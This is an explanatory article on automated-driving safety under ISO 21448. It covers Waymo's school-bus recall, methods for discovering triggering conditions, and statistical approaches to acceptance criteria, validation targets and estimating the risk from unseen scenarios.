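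Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path. Waymo noticed the first known case through field monitoring, also on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events.

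On this account, the stopped school bus was a familiar scenario that a software update made hazardous. Waymo does not say whether the update involved retraining a model, so the case is only indirect evidence about retraining. The scenario also may not have been in area 1 before August. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations by Waymo cars since May 2025, and any violations before the August release must have had another cause.

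Waymo chose improvement, and between 5 and 17 November it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that they would no longer prioritize clearing the way over waiting for the bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, also wanted a restriction. On 20 November it demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo refused. The restriction would have immediately prevented most encounters with school buses, but it would also have cut service by about eight hours a day.

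The behaviour recurred even after Waymo spent four hours in early December testing two of its cars with seven of the district's buses. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, for a total of 24 in the school year. A district police official compared this with other drivers, about 98% of whom did not receive a second citation that semester. The comparison is a bit unfair to Waymo because it sets a whole fleet against individual drivers, but repeated violations after a software update are still a bad sign, since an update should correct every car in the fleet.

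The January incident had a different cause from the one in the recall filing. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, as did five vehicles with human drivers. The November update could not have prevented this, because it corrected how the car weighed waiting against clearing the way, and here the car acted on a person's wrong answer. Under ISO 21448, developers would also have to analyse this cause of the same hazardous behaviour. Waymo's own figures also suggest more than one cause. Its filing linked 12 citations to the defect, but the Austin district had already counted 20 by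 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog summary of the filing, the query is not a finding that the remedy failed, and NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

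Even if most of the incidents happened after the update, it could still have made them less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and almost a year has passed since then, so a fair comparison would need the number of school buses the cars encountered in each period. Waymo responds that it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

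## How do engineers find triggering conditions?

Waymo's cars were already in service when the company learned that they were driving around stopped school buses. Clause 7 of ISO 21448 is about finding such problems earlier, through analysis, while the design is still easy to change. ISO calls the triggering conditions and insufficiencies found this way "potential" until someone has established a link to hazardous behaviour, and much of the published work never establishes one.

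### Two directions of analysis

Engineers can start with a known weakness and ask which conditions would expose it. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) describes a cruise-control radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. A slower car ahead on a curved road exposes this weakness, because the radar detects that car too late for braking to prevent a collision. In Betschinske and colleagues' summary of Clause 7, engineers first look for insufficiencies in the specification or implementation, then for the conditions that trigger them.

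An engineer can also start from a condition, such as a bend, and ask what it would do to each part of the car. She would find the radar's weakness again, but she might also learn that the camera loses sight of the outer lane marking, a weakness nobody had listed.

Both directions depend on what engineers already know. Engineers who start from known weaknesses will overlook the conditions that expose weaknesses they don't suspect, and those who start from a list of conditions will overlook any that the list omits.

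ISO also suggests more formal techniques. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, mention two from the 2021 draft. Cause tree analysis works backwards from an unwanted outcome to its possible causes. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts treat the car as a set of control loops and work out how each command could be unsafe. For example, the software could fail to brake when it should, brake when it shouldn't, brake too late or stop braking too soon. The analysts then look for reasons, including ones that involve no broken part. According to Adee and colleagues, ISO recommends exploratory techniques such as STPA when engineers don't sufficiently understand how the system and its surroundings interact.

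### The standard's lists of methods

ISO gives a general list of methods for the search, and Conrad and Schildbach select ten of them as relevant to software that plans a car's path. Engineers can analyse:

- the requirements;
- the operational design domain, use cases and scenarios;
- boundary values, meaning the extremes of what the design permits;
- dependencies between functions;
- triggering conditions that are common in similar systems;
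- field experience and lessons learnt;
- the system architecture, including redundancies;
- algorithms and their outputs or decisions;
- external and internal interfaces;
- the actuators and their limits.

A separate list for planning software has ten topics, which reflect both directions of analysis. Seven cover the road and the people on it, such as highway infrastructure and the behaviour of other drivers. The other three cover weaknesses developers know about, including gaps in the specification of machine learning. Clause 7 also has subclauses on sensors and actuators, and on misuse.

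These lists show engineers where to look for triggering conditions but give little guidance on how to find them. Conrad and Schildbach had to interpret ISO's techniques because, they say, ISO describes them only in very general terms. Adee and colleagues note that ISO lists scenario factors, without claiming the list is complete, but gives no concrete method for discovering new triggering conditions.

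### Experts analyse a motorway planner

Conrad and Schildbach applied seven entries from the two lists to a trajectory planner, the software that decides where the car should be over the next few seconds. Every 50 milliseconds, the planner uses a simplified physical model to predict the car's motion six seconds ahead, then looks for the path that best combines progress, lane keeping, distance from obstacles and smooth control within its limits. The initial operational design domain was the German Autobahn at up to 130 km/h, from −20 to +50 °C.

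They assumed that the planner always received an accurate map, a complete list of nearby objects and a reliable prediction of what those objects would do. This isolates weaknesses in planning, but it leaves out the failures of learned detectors. Some of their results were:

| Method | Potential triggering condition | Weakness it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Design domain, use cases and scenarios | A traffic jam in which drivers must clear a path for ambulances | The planner cannot form such a path |
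| System architecture | A gust of side wind on a bridge | The planner and the steering controller interact badly, and the car oscillates |
| Functional dependencies | A wild boar runs onto the road | The planner finds no safe path, or finds one too late |
| Algorithms and outputs | A very lopsided load | The simplified model no longer matches the car's motion |
| Boundary values | The strongest permitted side wind on the steepest permitted banking | The car cannot follow the planned path |
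| Common triggering conditions | Lane markings suddenly disappear | Unclear; the weakness may lie outside the planner |
| Environment and location | An oversized vehicle ahead | The planner finds no safe path, runs out of time or makes a dangerous manoeuvre |

The final list has 40 numbered triggering conditions, many with several variants, and 14 functional insufficiencies. Different methods often led to the same condition. The wrong-way driver, for example, came up in both the scenario analysis and the environment analysis. This overlap is only weak evidence that the list is complete, because the same two authors applied every method.

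The planner's mathematical solver can fail to find a path even when a safe one exists. Conrad and Schildbach exclude software and hardware faults and attribute this failure to unpredictable numerical problems. They know of no road condition that triggers it.

For boundary values, they propose simulating the extremes of the road, the manoeuvre and the vehicle. The number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable, so they limit the study to pairs of extremes and keep the other values normal. They name several suspicious pairs but leave the simulations to later work.

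The analysis nevertheless led to many changes in the design. For example, if the end of a traffic jam lies just beyond the planner's six-second horizon, the car may be going too fast to stop by the time the jam comes within it. Conrad and Schildbach therefore limit the speed to the available braking deceleration multiplied by six seconds. At their maximum deceleration of 10 m/s², the limit is 216 km/h, which has no effect on a car that already stays below 130 km/h. But the original design domain included roads with a friction coefficient of 0.15, where a car can brake at only about 1.5 m/s² and the limit drops to about 32 km/h.

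They also raised the minimum temperature to +4 °C to avoid snow and ice, and restricted the planner to motorways with game fences because of the boar. If the main planner cannot find a path, a backup planner on a separate computer can take over. The backup ignores comfort and traffic rules and uses a more realistic tyre model.

A fix for one triggering condition can make another worse. To prevent oscillation, the planner now leaves the first four steps of its previous path unchanged, which delays its reaction by 200 milliseconds. This is a disadvantage when an animal runs onto the road. Conrad and Schildbach accept the delay because human drivers typically take 600 to 1,000 milliseconds to react.

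Other measures are left to whoever builds the rest of the car. The surrounding system must recognise wrong-way drivers and handle them with a separate emergency planner. It must also estimate friction conservatively for the next six seconds, including on road the car hasn't reached yet. This makes sense for a supplier whose planner will go into several cars, but it leaves some of the hardest work undone. About half of the 40 conditions still need simulation, experiments or other analysis to show whether they matter.

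### Crash records as a source of ideas

Experts can only analyse the conditions they think of, so a study for the US Department of Transportation used records of fatal crashes to prompt them. The study, *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), examined a generic highway chauffeur, a system that drives by itself on the highway but needs a person ready to take over. It used ISO's 2019 specification, which had the earlier term "triggering event".

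The team described the system down to its sensors and individual algorithms, because limits such as glare in a camera depend on the technology. It identified four hazards, including leaving the lane and changing into an occupied one. It then used known technical limits and STPA to derive 59 potential triggering events related to the system, 22 related to foreseeable misuse, and 126 example measures.

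The team looked for environmental conditions in the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, the US database of fatal road crashes. For decades, its staff have coded the circumstances of each crash, such as a swerving trailer or a pedestrian without lights. The team combined these codes with ISO's factors and an existing description of design domains to produce 210 scenario variables.

One of these variables helped identify an easily overlooked weakness. When lane markings are missing, lane-centering systems commonly follow the vehicle ahead, so an erratic driver could lead the automated car out of its lane. Becker and colleagues suggest comparing the leading vehicle's path with surrounding landmarks. Another variable was crosswind, which a camera cannot see, but the car could detect it by comparing its planned path with its actual one.

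Crash records are a good source of strange human behaviour but a weaker source of machine perception errors. The database doesn't distinguish between human drivers and driving automation, and people rarely brake hard because they have mistaken a road sign for a car. Becker and colleagues offer the 210 variables as prompts for brainstorming rather than a checklist.

Becker and colleagues did no simulation or testing, so their 81 events are also only potential triggers. The industry experts they interviewed combine analysis with simulation, track tests and road tests. Road tests reveal new types of scenario by chance, but engineers can then simulate variations of them. The experts agreed that developers would probably never find all the unknown hazardous scenarios.

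### Storing expert knowledge in software

After two such studies, a company has long tables of conditions and weaknesses that engineers may struggle to reuse for the next car. Wan (2025) proposes an ontology to make them easier to reuse in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich with a supervisor from Mercedes-Benz. An ontology is a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them. Wan's ontology links driving scenarios, functional insufficiencies and hazardous manoeuvres, and a software tool uses these links to generate triggering conditions.

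For example, engineers might record that spray shortens a lidar's range, that lorries throw up spray on wet roads, and that a car brakes late when its lidar's range is short. The tool could then propose "following a lorry on a wet road" as a triggering condition, even if nobody had written down that combination. It could repeat this whenever the engineers changed a sensor.

This should make the analysis more consistent and help with combinations. But it won't supply facts that nobody has entered, and a large ontology could generate many harmless combinations. Wan says no mature method yet exists for identifying triggering conditions systematically, and claims only that the new framework has the potential to advance automated analysis. A convincing test would compare the tool's output with that of experienced engineers working on the same system.

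Kang, Nazem Tahmasebi and Chen also want to identify highly critical operating conditions automatically. Their scope is wider than SOTIF because it also includes functional faults and security attacks.

### Searching recorded drives for surprises

Adee and colleagues, most of whom work at the parts maker Bosch, let data tell the experts where to look. Their method needs recorded drives in which someone has labelled the vehicles that were really there, so that engineers can tell which ones the detector missed. It works as follows:

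1. Experts draw a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each condition to whatever it influences. In the Bosch network, a missed vehicle depends on occlusion (something hides part of it), truncation (part of it lies outside the sensor's view) and reflection. Weather affects road condition and lighting, and both affect reflection.
2. Software learns the strength of each connection by counting. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 fully visible vehicles, of which the detector missed 20. The network then gives a miss under those conditions a probability of 2%.
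3. The software applies the network to data it has set aside for testing. For each vehicle, it looks up the probability of what actually happened and works out how much of the training data was at least as improbable. This share is the p-value. If the 1,000 vehicles were the entire training set, a miss would have a p-value of about 2%.
4. The software flags a scene if more than 5% of its data points have p-values below 5%, with partial weight for ties. Three misses among 20 fully visible vehicles would be enough.
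5. Experts look at the flagged scenes. They either name a condition that the network lacks or accept the scene as a random occurrence.
6. They add the new condition to the network, learn the probabilities again and repeat the test. If the software now flags fewer scenes, the condition has explained some of the surprises.

Adee and colleagues tried this, mostly on European highways, using a car with four lidars on its roof and a neural network that detected vehicles. The size of their data set is unclear because they give it as about twenty thousand instances in one place, but elsewhere count 199,645 highway points and 863 urban ones.

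On average, the software flagged 3.68% of the test scenes, few enough for people to examine. In the test for missed vehicles, two experts found a possible new condition in 33 scenes and none in another 29. They often named more than one condition per scene. Traffic density and vehicle dimensions came up 20 times each, the vehicle's activity (such as moving or parked) 11 times, and cars loaded on a trailer five times. Eight of the explanations were errors in the data's labels.

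The team retested only a few candidates:

| Change to the network | Change in number of flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects missed vehicles | −24.52% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.50% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflection | +7.82% | Rejected |
| Highway or urban setting affects missed vehicles | −4.20% | Inconclusive |
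| Vehicle activity affects missed vehicles | +29.02% | Rejected |
| Truncation no longer affects missed vehicles | +0.45% | Inconclusive |

The experts therefore added traffic density as a cause of both occlusion and missed vehicles. They couldn't decide about the urban setting because it made up less than half a percent of the counted points.

This demonstrates the procedure well, but most engineers would already expect a lidar to have more trouble in dense traffic, where vehicles hide one another. Cars on a trailer are closer to what a developer would hope to find, since they are specific, unusual and absent from the original network. The team couldn't test them, however, because its data had no label for them. New conditions will often lack labels, so someone has to go back and label the recordings.

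The retest also doesn't prove that dense traffic causes the misses. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a missing third variable could explain the connection. Simulation can help because an engineer can change the traffic and keep everything else fixed. In *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions*, Neurohr (2023) estimates causal effects from data generated by the driving simulator CARLA. Roman Gansch of the Bosch team has also continued in this direction in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025).

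Because a surprise is measured against the normal rate of misses, no scene stands out if the detector misses dark cars equally often in every scene. The method also can't find a condition that the test cars never encountered. In the thesis on which this work draws, Adee calls such complete ignorance "ontological uncertainty" and says that developers can never entirely disregard it when a car operates in the open world.

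### From a robot's emergency brake to an automated search

Engineers can create triggering conditions instead of waiting to record them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes the usual sequence, in which engineers define the design domain, identify triggering conditions, turn these into concrete test scenarios and set pass criteria.

*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) follows a similar sequence for an emergency brake on a mobile robot. The robot is a hardware-in-the-loop platform, so engineers can test the function with real sensors and brakes instead of simulated ones. Four lidars detect obstacles, and the robot brakes if an obstacle comes closer than a calculated safe distance. In the basic scenario, the robot drives at constant speed along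 a dry road in clear weather towards a stationary object.

The team built a database of conditions from ISO's categories and a British standard on design domains. It runs from broad headings, such as weather, down to light, medium and heavy rain. Engineers add one condition at a time to the basic scenario and discuss its effect on sensing, on the processing of sensor data, on the decision and on braking. They concluded that:

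- heavy snow could shorten the lidars' range until the robot sees the object too late;
- heavy fog could look like an object and cause unnecessary braking;
- heavy rain could lengthen the stopping distance beyond what the robot calculates.

The rain example conflicts with Czarnecki and Kuwajima's account, in which a condition that never reaches the system's input cannot be a trigger. But it seems reasonable to call the rain a triggering condition here, because the robot's formula assumes fixed braking performance, a gap in the specification that a wet road exposes.

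These are expert judgements about a real robot, and the team reports no results from driving it in snow, fog or rain. The team started with single conditions because they make the cause of a hazard easier to identify, but this can hide dangerous combinations. With the robot's settings of 50 km/h, a one-second response time and braking at 5 m/s², its formula tells it to brake 40 metres before the object. Now suppose that fog reduces the lidars' range to 36 metres and rain reduces braking to 4 m/s²:

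| Conditions | Distance at which the robot reacts | Distance it needs to stop | Space left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and dry | 40 m | 33 m | 7 m |
| Fog | 36 m | 33 m | 3 m |
| Rain | 40 m | 38 m | 2 m |
| Fog and rain | 36 m | 38 m | −2 m |

The robot passes both single tests and hits the object when fog and rain occur together, still travelling at about 14 km/h.

An automated search can find such combinations. In falsification, engineers state a safety requirement, such as "the robot always stops before the object", and an optimiser looks for a scenario that violates it. It runs a scenario in simulation, measures how close the robot came to a collision, changes the conditions and tries again. That distance is more useful for guiding the search than a pass or fail result. The robot passes the first three runs in the table, but the space left shrinks from seven metres to three in fog and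 two in rain, which suggests trying fog and rain together.

Real searches involve many more conditions, and the safety margin may not change smoothly as they vary. A detector might detect a pedestrian at one sun angle, miss her at the next and detect her again after that. Optimisers therefore have to combine small changes to promising scenarios with tests of very different ones. Otherwise they can spend the whole search refining the first failure they find.

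A plain search for the worst outcome can also lead to absurd scenarios, such as five pedestrians running into the road at once. Adaptive stress testing deals with this by looking for the most likely failure. At each step of the simulation, the search chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a change in a pedestrian's speed. It receives a reward if the run ends in failure and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance. Suppose one route to a collision needs a single 1-in-10,000 event, and another needs three independent 1-in-10 events. The second route has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so it scores higher even though three things have to go wrong. The search will still underestimate the probability of fog on a wet road if engineers wrongly treat the two as independent.

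After the optimiser returns a failing run, engineers still have to work out which condition caused the failure. They can remove the fog, for example, then the rain, and see whether the failure disappears. They should also test nearby values, because a failure that occurs at exactly one setting may be an artefact of the simulation.

### Language models as scenario writers

An optimiser can only change settings that engineers have given it, such as the density of fog. It can't generate a scene with a sofa on the road unless someone has put a sofa in the simulator. Language models could help because they can propose scenes in words and convert them into a format that a simulator can run.

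*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system of this general kind. Agentic AI usually means software, typically built around a language model, that carries out a task in several steps. Here it generates scenario layouts as structured text, and the Unity game engine runs each one against navigation software. If the navigation software violates a safety boundary, the framework records the scenario as area 3, meaning it was unknown and hazardous. It saves the layout, a written description and the measurements so that engineers can reproduce the failure.

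The label "area 3" is generous, because the example triggering conditions (occlusion, clutter and narrow passages) would already be on any robotics engineer's list. A particular arrangement of obstacles may still be a new example of a known type. The framework also represents the world as a grid of symbols rather than as realistic images, so it can easily turn "narrow passage" into a layout but would not reveal a camera's trouble with low sun.

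It is still sensible for the model to suggest scenes and the simulator to decide whether the navigation software failed, because a harmless scene then wastes only one simulation run. A model that filled in an expert's analysis sheet would need closer checking, since it could easily invent a plausible connection between a condition and a weakness. To show that such models add something, a trial would have to count the types of condition they found that experts and ordinary optimisers had missed.

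### What each method can discover

| Method | Can discover | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert analysis from known weaknesses | Conditions that expose them, before anyone builds the car | Weaknesses that nobody suspects |
| Expert analysis from lists of conditions | New weaknesses to familiar conditions | Conditions missing from the list; most combinations |
| Ontology | Combinations of recorded facts | Facts that nobody has entered |
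| Bayesian network and hypothesis test | Unnamed conditions in recorded drives | Conditions absent from the recordings; weaknesses that affect every scene equally |
| Optimiser in simulation | Combinations that no expert would try | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Language model with a simulator | Scenes outside the engineers' usual lists | Anything the simulator leaves out; unusual ideas may be rare |
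| Hardware test | Effects on real sensors and brakes | Conditions that are hard or dangerous to create |
| Road driving | Conditions that nobody has imagined | Conditions too rare for the distance driven |

The methods work best together. An expert might notice cars on a trailer in a recording, add trailers to the simulator and use an optimiser to vary their position and load. Engineers could then run a few of the worst cases on a test track. The experts in the US study described roughly this process, which uses each method where it costs least.

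A failure in simulation shows that the software can behave dangerously when it receives certain inputs. It is a reliable guide to what would happen on the road only if those inputs can occur there and the simulated sensors and vehicle behave like the real ones. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues say the main difficulty in validating a system by simulation is modeling the sensors realistically. Simulated fog might produce too many false lidar points or too few, so a robot could fail in the simulator and pass in real fog, or the reverse.

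Planning failures found in simulation probably carry over to real roads more easily than perception failures. A planner receives positions and speeds, which a simulator can reproduce almost exactly. If it drives into a merging lorry despite having correct information about it, the developers have a problem regardless of the graphics. A detector that misses a computer-generated pedestrian, however, may be reacting to the way the simulator draws skin or shadows. Engineers can check this by looking for similar scenes in recorded drives or by staging the scene with a dummy on a test track.

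A system that passes in simulation may still fail on the road. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, for example, assumed ideal sensors, so they are weak evidence of how often a real radar and camera would have detected the pedestrian in time.

The share of failing runs doesn't give a failure rate for the road either, because the optimiser chose those runs for being dangerous. If 300 of 1,000 runs end in a collision, the engineers have 300 examples to study, possibly all with the same cause. To estimate how often the car would fail, they also need to know how often drivers encounter each cause.

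## How is the risk from undiscovered scenarios estimated and judged acceptable?

A list of triggering conditions, however long, does not show how often a car will encounter something not on it. Under Clause 11 of ISO 21448, developers must still show before release that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is low enough. This requires a limit on risk and a way to measure risks whose causes nobody has identified.

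### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

The limit on risk is called the acceptance criterion, which ISO 21448 defines as a "criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk". It defines a validation target as a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met" (both quoted in Putze et al., *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*). For example, a company's acceptance criterion might be at most one severe injury in 100 million hours of driving. Its validation target might be 15,000 hours of test driving without unintended braking, if it judges that to be enough evidence that it meets the criterion.

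The standard leaves the number to the developer. Betschinske and colleagues list four principles that it offers for choosing one:

- positive risk balance, under which using the system must on average reduce risk compared with human driving;
- "globally at least as good" (GAMAB, from the French), under which a new system must be at least as safe as comparable ones already in use;
- minimum endogenous mortality, under which a technology may add only a small amount to the lowest natural death rate of any age group;
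- "as low as reasonably practicable", under which developers keep reducing risk until further measures would cost far too much for what they achieve.

These can lead to different numbers. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, calculate that a twentieth of the minimum endogenous mortality is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour for a car that drives 400 hours a year. To illustrate positive risk balance, they use an invented rate for human drivers in motorway traffic jams of 10 deaths in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. Positive risk balance is the stricter criterion in this example. It becomes stricter still if the developer narrows the operational design domain to easy conditions, because human drivers also crash less often there.

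Putze and colleagues point out that none of the relevant clauses requires a number, since developers may evaluate every risk qualitatively. Aviation standards, by contrast, limit catastrophic failures to fewer than 10⁻⁹ per hour. ISO 21448 does require that there be no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. A car that regularly failed to detect people in wheelchairs would not meet this requirement, even if it were safer than human drivers overall.

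Law and regulation also have some influence on the choice. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires assessors of such systems to be competent in ISO 21448, and German law accepts compliance with the standard as proof that a safety assessment is state of the art.

Annex C of ISO 21448 illustrates the whole calculation with automatic emergency braking. The annex is informative guidance on verification and validation, so developers may use another method. In the example, unintended braking must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If a country's drivers cover 600 billion kilometres a year and have 200,000 such collisions, the limit is one unintended braking per 3 million kilometres. Developers should use the highest plausible distance and the lowest plausible number of collisions, which makes the limit stricter. The limit is already strict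 because the calculation counts every unintended braking as a crash.

### From harm to hazardous behaviour

Annex C also has a way to relax that assumption, which both Betschinske and colleagues and Putze and colleagues reproduce. It breaks the accepted rate of harm into four parts:

accepted rate of harm = rate of hazardous behaviour × chance of exposure × chance that nobody controls the situation × chance of severe injury

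Suppose the company accepts 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour from unintended braking. Another car is following closely in 5% of cases, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those, and 1% of the collisions injure someone severely. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.00005, so one unintended braking in 20,000 leads to a severe injury. Dividing 10⁻⁸ by 0.00005 gives an allowed rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one unintended braking every 5,000 hours. Testers can measure this rate, but measuring the injury rate directly would take a very long time.

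The result is only as accurate as the three factors. If a car is following closely in 10% of cases rather than 5%, the allowed rate halves. Betschinske and colleagues note that the calculation also ignores how uncertain each factor is.

Putze and colleagues have three further objections. First, the formula treats the chance of severe injury as depending only on whether somebody controls the situation, although the car's behaviour also affects it. Unintended braking, for example, can be a light touch of the brakes or a full emergency stop, which lead to different crashes. Second, the formula covers only one hazardous behaviour. If five behaviours can cause the same injury, they have to share the limit, which leaves 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for each if the other factors are equal. Third, Annex C assumes that the factors are known from field data, but they can depend on the system. A car whose routing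 favours motorways, or that can operate only behind another vehicle, is more often behind a lorry when ice falls off the lorry's roof.

Their replacement sums over every known combination of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event. This corrects the arithmetic but has no term for an undiscovered trigger, because it assumes that harm arises only from combinations someone has identified. Counting hazardous behaviour on the road avoids this problem, because testers can record unintended braking without knowing what caused it.

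### How long to drive without an event

Annex C assumes that hazardous behaviour follows a Poisson distribution, meaning that events happen one at a time, independently, and at a constant average rate. If the rate is r per hour, the chance of no events in T hours is e^(−rT).

The developer wants a car that is worse than the limit to have little chance of passing. For 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%, so e^(−rT) must be at most 0.05. In general, for confidence C:

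T = −ln(1 − C) / r

With C = 0.95, the numerator is almost exactly 3, so the required time is about 3 divided by the allowed rate. For 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, this is about 15,000 hours. Without the decomposition, the company would need 300 million hours without a severe injury.

A car exactly at the limit would pass only one time in twenty, and a worse car less often. This does not mean that a car that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the limit.

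The rule is also hard on good cars. If one event occurs, the car fails, and Betschinske and colleagues explain that the developer cannot just keep driving to make up for it, because extra attempts give a bad car more chances to pass. A developer can decide in advance to allow one event, but the test then takes about 23,700 hours:

| True rate of hazardous behaviour | Chance of passing, no events allowed | Chance of passing, one event allowed |
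|---|---|---|
| At the limit | 5% | 5% |
| Half the limit | 22% | 31% |
| A tenth of the limit | 74% | 92% |

A developer who wants to pass at the first attempt therefore needs a car that is much safer than the criterion demands.

The Poisson assumptions can fail for ordinary reasons. A test that runs from May to September provides little evidence about driving in snow. An oddly placed road sign could make one commuter's car brake twice a day while the rest of the fleet never passes the sign, so the braking events would not be independent.

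In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far cars would have to drive to demonstrate a low death rate. For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US average at the time, the zero-event rule requires 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph (40 km/h) would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

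At that speed, 15,000 hours is only 375,000 miles. The shorter test needs fewer miles mainly because it counts a much more frequent event and relies on the three factors to link that event to injuries. A large commercial fleet could cover the longer distance in about two and a half years at the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported for Waymo in 2025. But Waymo drives those miles with customers on board, so they cannot justify the original release.

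Betschinske and colleagues say that applying the usual calculation to higher levels of automation gives infeasible targets. They quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that a Level 3 system (one that drives itself but may ask a person to take over) needs about as much road testing as a Level 2 system, which a driver supervises constantly. That amount of testing would be affordable, but it does not follow from the zero-event rule, because a driver who is not watching the road prevents fewer accidents.

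For known triggers, Annex C allows a test far quicker than 15,000 hours of driving. Suppose a parked car's door opens in front of the vehicle once every 50 hours, and the limit for hitting such doors is again 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The vehicle can then hit at most one door in 100, and 300 staged openings without a collision would show this with 95% confidence. If the frequency of openings is also an estimate, both it and the collision rate can be estimated with 97.5% confidence, which gives at least 95% overall. The test then needs about 370 openings.

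### Estimating what has not appeared yet

Road driving also provides some information about conditions that have not yet appeared. The standard tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which estimates the chance that the next observation will be of an unseen type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), a paper on the risks of deploying machine learning, traces the estimate to the statistician I. J. Good in 1953.

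Suppose a test fleet drives 10,000 hours and its engineers record 200 encounters with triggering conditions. These belong to 40 types, 12 of which appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next encounter will involve a new type is 12 divided by 200, or about 6%.

This works because any of the 200 encounters could have come last. For 12 of them, the type does not occur among the other 199, so each of those 12 would have been a new type if it had come last. The next encounter should be of a new type about as often, or roughly 12 times in 200.

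A type with probability p appears exactly once in n observations with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), so on average it adds p(1 − p)^(n−1) to the estimate. Its average contribution to the true unseen probability is p(1 − p)^n. These averages differ by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to one for rare types.

To compare the result with an acceptance criterion, the company can divide by hours instead. Twelve types in 10,000 hours suggests an unfamiliar condition about every 830 hours. If one in ten of these makes the car brake for no reason, the unfamiliar conditions contribute 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ events per hour, more than half of the allowed 2 × 10⁻⁴. The "one in ten" is a guess, because the estimate covers only how often new conditions will appear, not how badly the car will handle them.

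It is also imprecise when there are few observations. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) analyses its average squared error, and *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit that holds with a chosen confidence. If f is the number of types seen once, n the number of observations and δ the accepted chance that the limit is wrong, the unseen probability is at most:

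f/n + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ)/n)

With 200 observations and a 5% chance of error, the second term, the margin, is 36 percentage points, so the company could claim only that the chance of a new type is below 42%. With 20,000 observations the margin falls to 3.6 points, and reducing it to a tenth of a point would take about 25 million. The margin also grows with the number of checks if the company wants all of them to be valid. With 20,000 observations, ten checks would raise it from 3.6 to 4.4 points.

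Like the size of the scenario areas, the estimate depends on how finely engineers divide what the car encounters into types. When the types are narrower, more of them appear only once, which raises the estimate. Engineers also decide when a type counts as familiar. After one encounter with a trailer, trailers are no longer an unseen type, but that encounter hardly shows how well the car copes with them. *Blind-Spot Mass* therefore sets a minimum number of observations and estimates how much of real use involves types observed fewer times than that.

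### Why a deliberate search distorts the estimate

Good–Turing estimation assumes that the observations are a random sample of what the car will encounter in use. Most of the search methods in Clause 7 are designed to avoid random sampling, because it yields mostly uneventful driving.

The estimate has no bearing on the road if the way failures are collected determines how often each type repeats. Suppose an optimiser finds 200 failures in simulation, all of three types, and each type appears more than once. The estimate is zero, but only because the optimiser kept returning to the same places. If a manager instead pays engineers for every new type of failure and ignores repeats, they may hand in 200 types seen once each, and the estimate is 100%.

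Road tests can have a milder form of the same problem. Test drivers may work mostly at night, or choose routes with many junctions because more happens there. Betschinske and colleagues give such routes their lowest rating on threats to validity, though they call their ratings subjective. They also conclude that no alternative can fully replace driving in real traffic.

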